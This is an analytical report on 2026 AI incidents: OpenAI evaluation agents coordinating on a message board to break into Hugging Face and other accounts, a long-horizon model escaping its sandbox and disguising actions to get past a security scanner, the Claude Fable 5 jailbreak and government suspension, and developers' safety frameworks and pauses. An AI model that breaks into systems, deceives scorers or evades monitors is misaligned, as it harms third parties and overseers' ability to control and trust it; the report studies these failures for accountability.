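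The attack on OpenAI's systems was separate from the one on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, this alert would never have come. Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its records, so it might have made the connection first.

### Who learned what, and when

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the same day it discovered it, and told the public the next day. Nearly all the delay in disclosing the break-in was therefore the time OpenAI took to notice the connection. The earlier warnings took longer to become public.

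| Event in 2026 | Who found it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access in training, May | A team at OpenAI, late May | No outside victim identified | 5 August |
| Takeover of the package service, 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | JFrog, 6 July | 5 August |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI told it of the connection on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
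| Use of accounts on four other services, mostly 9–13 July | OpenAI, after 19 July | OpenAI was still notifying owners on 28 July | 28 July |
| Takeover of an OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | OpenAI, the same day | OpenAI was the victim | 5 August |

The first statement, which OpenAI (2026) labelled preliminary, contained errors. It described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but a week later the company clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The statement also presented the break-in as an attempt to steal test answers, an explanation that the outside researchers later revised.

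Others in the industry wanted much more detail from OpenAI. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a demand to know how the model had rationalised its behaviour. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the investigation was still under way. Two days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

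OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first statement. That is not especially slow for an incident involving hundreds of agents, and the error about motive shows the risk of explaining too soon. But a company whose user accounts have been taken over needs to know which ones, and can wait for the explanation. The 28 July update handled this reasonably well. It gave the number of accounts and what the agents had used them for, and left the causes for later.

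Staff did know about the May and June warnings at the time, and these were the facts outsiders most needed to judge OpenAI's decisions. The public first heard about the message board at a security conference on 5 August. Even on 26 August, OpenAI's accounts of the missed warnings differed. Its blog post admitted a mistake by saying that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but the technical report said only that they "could have".

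After both reports, OpenAI still had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Companies can use the benchmark's standard instructions or rewrite them, so outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI's wording encouraged the agents to persist.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

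Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free access to its models worth about $400,000 for the analysis.

The team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. On the first two visits it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could make the agents look more single-minded than they were. The team pointed this out, and OpenAI provided a much broader set on the third visit. To check how complete that set was, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that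 had written them. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of text that proves it succeeded. The agents had worked out how to produce that string without doing the task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating.

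They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents' belief about the scorer was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

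Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their actions in the record. The known cases were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people. The search might have missed more capable tampering.

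Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the others. For experiments that might crash an agent's run and make it fail its task, coordinators recruited agents with little time left. Agents also refused some proposals. When one suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

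The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes that they sometimes caught late. In one case, its analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

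OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the authors paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

In a footnote they also admitted to a conflict that contracts don't capture. They knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents, and that concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is a reason to trust their account of what the agents did, since people who wanted to hide a bias probably wouldn't describe it. It is also a reason to discount the report's praise for OpenAI's cooperation and to suspect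 that they sometimes softened the wording.

The larger limitation is the inquiry's scope. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. It therefore provides independent evidence about the agents but almost none about the people who decided to let them continue. The public depends on OpenAI's account of the decisions made in May, June and early July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

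### A misaligned collective or a badly set task

People who accept these facts can still disagree about what they mean. One interpretation is that OpenAI should have expected this outcome because it gave persistent hacking agents impossible tasks, enormous budgets and an insecure sandbox.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The 700 agents that attacked were at most 3.5% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. When OpenAI later ran its models on the same kind of task with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

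On this reading, the right response is to remove the broken tasks, give agents a way to report that a task is impossible, and build a better sandbox. The models that customers use would need no new restrictions.

The other reading is that the agents formed a misaligned collective. They adopted one another's goals and pursued access and credentials with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so it should continue. On this reading, a better-designed test would only postpone the problem, and the developer should withdraw the model from use, retrain it, and examine related models for the same tendencies.

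The training records are evidence that the first reading is not a complete explanation. The agents that started the message board in May were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database, and had not been told to hack anything. In another training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post. The interface had no such function, so the agent took control of the machine to make the change. Developers cannot simply avoid impossible tasks. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to ensure that every problem in a large training run has a legitimate solution, and customers will set impossible tasks as well. If a model responds to such a task by attacking a third party, the model has a fault regardless of who wrote the task.

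The word "collective" may suggest too much unity, since agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait, and a few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They also warned that the AI agents they used for analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

This was misalignment on either reading, because nobody intended the model to use these methods. The impossible tasks and the weak sandbox explain when it happened, and what the model had learned in training explains much of why it responded as it did. Each reading therefore justifies part of OpenAI's response, which included repairing its sandboxes and locking away the research model.

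The readings differ most on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a minor part in the attack and remained available to customers. The hundredfold reduction is a good argument for OpenAI's decision to keep it available, since it concerns the model with its normal safeguards on. But the figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and customers use the model far more than evaluators do, so even a rate a hundred times lower could produce incidents. Continued service was therefore justified only with close monitoring.

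The public debate was less careful. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, saw OpenAI's announcement as publicity first and an apology second. OpenAI's account supports both readings, since the company calls the incident both a "warning shot" for the world and an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events.

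### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation completely and initially cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment. This slowed unrelated work, but it was reasonable because nobody yet knew how far the agents had got and OpenAI could restore access piece by piece. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

Shutting down the research model took longer than one might expect for a system with few users. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off. On 25 July OpenAI also stopped training and using models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. A developer that plans to rely on shutdown in an emergency needs an up-to-date list of every copy.

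The lasting changes cover the sandbox, the model and the staff. High-risk work must now run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that an agent can't escape through a single unknown weakness. In training, OpenAI is rewarding models more for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

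The most important change for staff is that OpenAI now expects those on call to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff knew the alert was real but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to pause it.

On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets. The pause might have been delayed, because the alert came from a network security tool and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later, so they would not have known at first which activity to pause. OpenAI is developing controls that can stop every evaluation of a given type, and a system that ends a run if the people on call don't respond.

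How much the rule disrupts work depends on the number of false alarms. If staff receive ten severe alerts a week and can't clear two of them in time, they interrupt two runs, which is a minor disruption. At 200 alerts a week, the same proportion would mean 40 interruptions, and people under pressure to finish their experiments would start finding reasons to call an alert false. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules matter as much as the time limit, because the worst decision in July was to restart a run.

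OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company has an interest in showing that it has solved the problem. It had also used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour, so a test on the same incident is an easy one. The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an attack that looked different.

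An earlier alarm might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had an alarm two weeks beforehand, and the staff who received it understood roughly what was happening. The failure was in the decision that followed, and replaying the logs cannot test whether people would now decide differently.

### Why disclosed incidents cannot rank developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed that agents had acted against outside systems during evaluations in 2026. An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and then discloses it, so the developer with the most disclosed incidents does not necessarily have the most dangerous models. The invented figures below show how misleading a comparison of incident counts can be.

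| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 100 |
| Share it finds | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents found | 18 | 10 |
| Share of those it publishes | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents disclosed | 18 | 5 |

Developer B's models cause five times as many incidents, but Developer A discloses more than three times as many.

The real cases show the same effect within a single company. OpenAI's first statement named one victim. A week later, after more searching, the company added accounts on four other services and a few more from other evaluations. Later reviews added the events of May. Anthropic's count rose from three to four between July and August. Both counts rose because people looked again, so the increases are not evidence that the models had become worse.

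Discovery also depends on the victim. Hugging Face has a security team that could detect the intrusion, contain it and reconstruct thousands of events. A small business without one might never have noticed, or might have blamed an ordinary criminal. Disclosed incidents therefore probably overrepresent attacks on well-defended targets and attacks on the developer itself, like the one of 19 July. UK AISI's case came to light because its own security team noticed it, and a tester with weaker monitoring could have run the same agents without noticing anything to report.

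To compare developers, an outsider would need to know how many runs each had searched, what the agents could access during those runs and how many incidents the search would have missed. The last is the hardest to find out, but it can be estimated. The METR and Redwood investigators traced 100 random messages back to their authors to estimate how much their own data had missed. Similarly, a developer could hide known examples in its logs and count how many its search recovers. An outside evaluator could run the same search at several companies.

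Ranking developers by raw counts would also make the counts less reliable. A company that expects customers or regulators to hold each disclosed incident against it has a reason to search less thoroughly, define incidents more narrowly and keep outside investigators away. Wijk and colleagues considered this last reaction when deciding how to word their report. Regulators can reduce the incentive by treating failures to search and delays in telling victims more severely than incidents the developer found and reported promptly.

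## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5: was it an overreaction?

In June 2026, while OpenAI's staff were letting warnings about their agents pass, the US government acted within about a day of receiving a report about Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5. Its order took the model off the market worldwide. Researchers had found a way past the filters meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. This was a failure of safeguards against misuse, not misalignment, because nobody claimed that the model had done anything its users had not asked for. But officials, like a developer with a misaligned model, had to decide how much service to interrupt on early evidence.

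### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

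On 26 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available for three days before its withdrawal, returned on 1 July after nearly nineteen days offline.

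### What the government had been told

Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Press reports, citing unnamed sources, soon traced the evidence to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic confirmed this on 30 June, writing that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

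Neither the government nor Amazon has confirmed this. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, referred only to a trusted partner of both sides. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, declined to tell a House committee whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The Amazon report certainly existed, but how much it influenced the decision is less clear.

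Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). It also develops its own AI models. As an investor and supplier, it loses money when a Claude model goes offline, but as a rival it may gain customers. Its warning is probably more credible than one from a competitor that would lose no money. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios, but nobody can judge their motives without knowing who they are.

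The best outside description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request, but they got it to help repair the code. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

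Anthropic's account changed slightly. On 12 June it mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos.

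These tests show that the Amazon demonstration was unremarkable, but they don't show how much of the model's hacking ability the technique could unlock. If the flaws were easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit, the result would have looked much the same whether the researchers had unlocked a little of that ability or all of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a better test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. A tester would use Fable 5 and the reported technique to attack real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. The tester wouldn't know where the flaw was. If they did no better than people using the weaker models, the jailbreak would add no extra danger. Anthropic's published account does not include such a test.

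### The critics' case

About 100 security professionals, led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, asked Lutnick to lift the order. They argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reports. If so, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model, and the order would have prevented very little harm. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the government did not restrict Daybreak, a comparable OpenAI product. Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, similarly argues in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that the problem is the general increase in AI capabilities, so acting against one model won't help.

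The order also suited the problem poorly. Americans can also use a jailbreak to commit cybercrime, but the order applied only to foreigners. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, so a way around Fable 5's filters was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. And it barred UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and could have helped establish how serious the jailbreak was.

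Part of the trouble was the legal instrument Commerce used, an "is-informed" letter, which is a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. The essay also argues that access to a model may not be an export, since customers get answers without seeing the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce itself had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. These objections concern whether the order was lawful rather than whether it was proportionate, but they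 help explain why it was so broad.

Other critics suspected the government's motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to allow it unrestricted lawful use of Claude. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, and called it "simply cartoonish". Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export restrictions, but wanted a transparent process with consistent standards.

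Francesco Bailo, who studies AI at the University of Sydney, argues in his article on the suspension that governments should plan for safeguards to fail, because jailbreakers will always get past guardrails and regulation will always lag behind the technology. Such planning requires trust, which he thinks the administration has shown little ability to build. Although he criticizes the administration, he does not say that the government overreacted.

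### The case for the order

The best argument for acting is Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model underneath, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) adds a legal argument for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

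The threshold rule supports some kind of quick action. If a full jailbreak would have done 50 times as much harm as a short suspension, a 2% chance that Amazon had found one was enough to justify suspending Fable 5 while somebody checked. On the Friday afternoon, before anyone had published comparisons with weaker models, an estimate of 2% or more was defensible.

The suspension also caused little disruption because Fable 5 had been in service for only three days. Customers still had Opus 4.8, so most lost only the difference between the two models. For some, that was more than an inconvenience. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that their software might have switched to the newest model automatically and that they might need to validate a replacement before using it. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals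 in the UK had been using Fable 5. Nobody seems to have added up what the shutdown cost customers.

Sacks also says that officials tried a milder approach first, asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Sources close to Anthropic say the company got 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true. Amodei did argue to officials that the jailbreak was narrow, and a developer in his position has strong reasons to think so. But 90 minutes is too short for a company to test a claim about a threat when nobody has explained it.

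The public may also not have seen all the evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If they had good grounds, the order would be much easier to defend. But Semafor could not find out what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and promised closer cooperation. This is mild evidence against a large hidden threat, because officials who knew of a more serious breach would probably have kept the controls in place.

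### What a narrower response would have looked like

Fable 5 already sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of answering them. The government and Anthropic therefore had options other than leaving Fable 5 alone or switching everything off.

| Response | What it would have stopped | Who would have lost service |
|---|---|---|
| Send many more security-related requests to Opus 4.8 | The reported technique, if the filter recognised it | Programmers and security staff, for some of their work |
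| Suspend Fable 5 and keep Mythos 5 running | Every jailbreak of Fable 5 | All Fable 5 users |
| Bar foreign nationals from both models | Foreign use of either model | In practice, every user of both |

Suspending Fable 5 for a few days was defensible given what officials could have known that Friday, especially if Anthropic had refused to do anything less. Suspending Mythos 5 as well was an overreaction based on the public evidence, and so was keeping Fable 5 offline for two and a half weeks. By 15 June, Anthropic, Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter had all argued that weaker models could do what the report described. Officials could have checked this by having the government's own testers run a comparison like the one Mowshowitz proposed, which should take only days.

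Officials could also have acted before the launch, when a delay would not have interrupted anyone's service. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that officials had not objected.

### Stricter filters after the return

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks weaker, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

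Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It has not said how many more, and the 99% figure covers only detection. If the classifier wrongly flagged one more request in 200, a programmer who sends 100 a day would, on average, get an extra answer from a weaker model every two days. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that this burden falls on defenders, most of whom will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expects other American developers to make their filters oversensitive to avoid similar orders. The suspension was reversible, but the additional false flags it led to have continued since it ended.

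### Lessons for cases of misalignment

An export licence limits who may use a model, but not the model's tools, autonomy or network access. It would therefore do almost nothing about a misaligned model, which could cause the same harm while working for an American bank. The US government responded more mildly when AI agents misbehaved that autumn, even though some of them had broken into real companies.

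Officials should also give the developer their reasons, privately if the details are dangerous. A developer that knows what a model did can look for the same fault in related models and may find a less drastic remedy. It can also point out errors in the evidence. The Geomblog's *The "fable" of Anthropic and the USG* (2026) sketches a process in which independent testers look for risks, tell the company what they find and make sure it fixes the problem. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. That would be especially damaging in cases of misalignment, because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs.

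A shared scale of severity would make those conversations easier. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, so if the scale had existed on 12 June, the parties would at least have known to test that. Only the first two measures have obvious counterparts for misalignment, which are how much harm the model could do and in how many settings it misbehaves.

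Anthropic also needed to know what would end the suspension. The day after the order, Sacks wrote on X that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. That condition was workable because Anthropic could run the technique against the new classifier and count how often it still succeeded. It is harder for a developer to show that retraining has fixed a misaligned model, since the model may behave well only because it recognises the test. An exit condition for misalignment would therefore have to allow a gradual return, with limited tools and close monitoring at first, and specify what the monitors must find before each restriction ends.

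## Developers' written rules and the pauses of 2026

Developers publish frontier safety frameworks that explain how they will recognise a dangerous model and what they will do about it, including when they will stop and restart work. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. If these frameworks worked as intended, an outsider could use them to predict when a developer would stop training a model or withdraw it, and when it would resume. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, so outsiders can now compare the rules with what the companies did.

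### Commitments without a trigger

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes what a usable commitment would look like. The developer chooses a measurable level of risk and the level of safeguards it requires. If a model reaches that level of risk and its safeguards fall short, the developer pauses development or deployment until they meet the required level.

The twelve frameworks fell far short of this. The assessors scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better using commitments that already existed. The scores apply only to the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework requires.

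Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. A promise to consider a pause where appropriate doesn't specify when to pause, so a developer can hardly break it. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to keep the wording vague.

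OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has firmer triggers. OpenAI may not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

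Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt more directly with misalignment. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), it called for a case identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to "acceptable levels". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve a response plan once a model reached an "alert threshold". But it did not specify what the plan had to contain, so the company could apparently comply by continuing to train the model under closer monitoring.

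OpenAI's triggers also depend on capability rather than propensity. If a new model is no more capable than the last one but breaks its restrictions twice as often, it crosses no new threshold. The assessors found that companies, across the twelve frameworks, mostly responded to the risk of losing control of a model with open research directions instead of specific measures. Coverage of internal use is also patchy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models but internal ones only "in some cases". Yet every pause described below began at least partly with something a model did in training, testing or internal use.

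### A model that kept trying

The table lists OpenAI's main restrictions of 2026, apart from its emergency measures in July. Several affected reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Restriction | Trigger | Scope | Length | Grounds for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | It got around its sandbox and a security scanner | Internal use of one model | No dates given; over several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards did better in a replay test |
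| August training pause | Hugging Face break-in; early signs of Critical cyber capability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Largest planned training run | The same | One run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| September pause | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Attack tests, repairs and better monitoring |
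| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and overstepping than in GPT-6 Astra | One release | Permanent | None; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

OpenAI had designed the long-horizon model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, while this one often kept trying.

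In one internal evaluation, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's rules required entrants to submit results to a public website. The model followed those rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries credited it.

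Conflicting instructions partly explain that case, but they do not explain another in which the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised the next one and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing controls checked the model's actions one at a time, and each could look acceptable on its own. After pausing internal access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. The work continues if the user decides the alarm was false, which keeps interruptions short but leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished.

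OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gave no numbers. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly, so even numbers would have allowed only a rough comparison.

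The low-severity cases are less reassuring than their label. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other OpenAI employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out. Neither case did much harm, but similar actions could do a lot of harm if they succeeded.

The pause was still proportionate because it affected only a limited internal deployment, and OpenAI was right to restore access gradually. In July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. But the replay concerned internal deployment, and the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in ran without misalignment monitors. OpenAI had already seen a persistent model break out of a sandbox to finish a task, but it applied that lesson too narrowly.

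### The August pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run because it first wanted to use smaller runs to check the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". This condition did not specify how much evidence was needed, so outsiders could not tell from it whether OpenAI had gathered enough when it restarted the run on 28 August.

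The conditions for individual research jobs were more concrete. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one, giving priority to safety and alignment research, and let them resume if they met the new isolation requirements. Engineers can check whether a job is isolated much more easily than whether a model is aligned.

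Whether OpenAI did what its framework required is debatable. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework as committing the company to pause development once a model reached the Critical level. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI kept to its rule if those requirements count as a "Critical standard", and OpenAI itself decides whether they do.

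To its credit, OpenAI acted before it had to. It concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The finding means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. When the possible loss is that large, "cannot rule out" is a good enough reason to stop work that is not yet secure.

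OpenAI also bore most of the burden. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, though work on customer products continued. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

It is unclear what triggered the pause. OpenAI's announcement attributed its new urgency to two developments, the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. But according to Forlini, the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Outsiders cannot predict from these statements whether OpenAI would pause training after a similar break-in.

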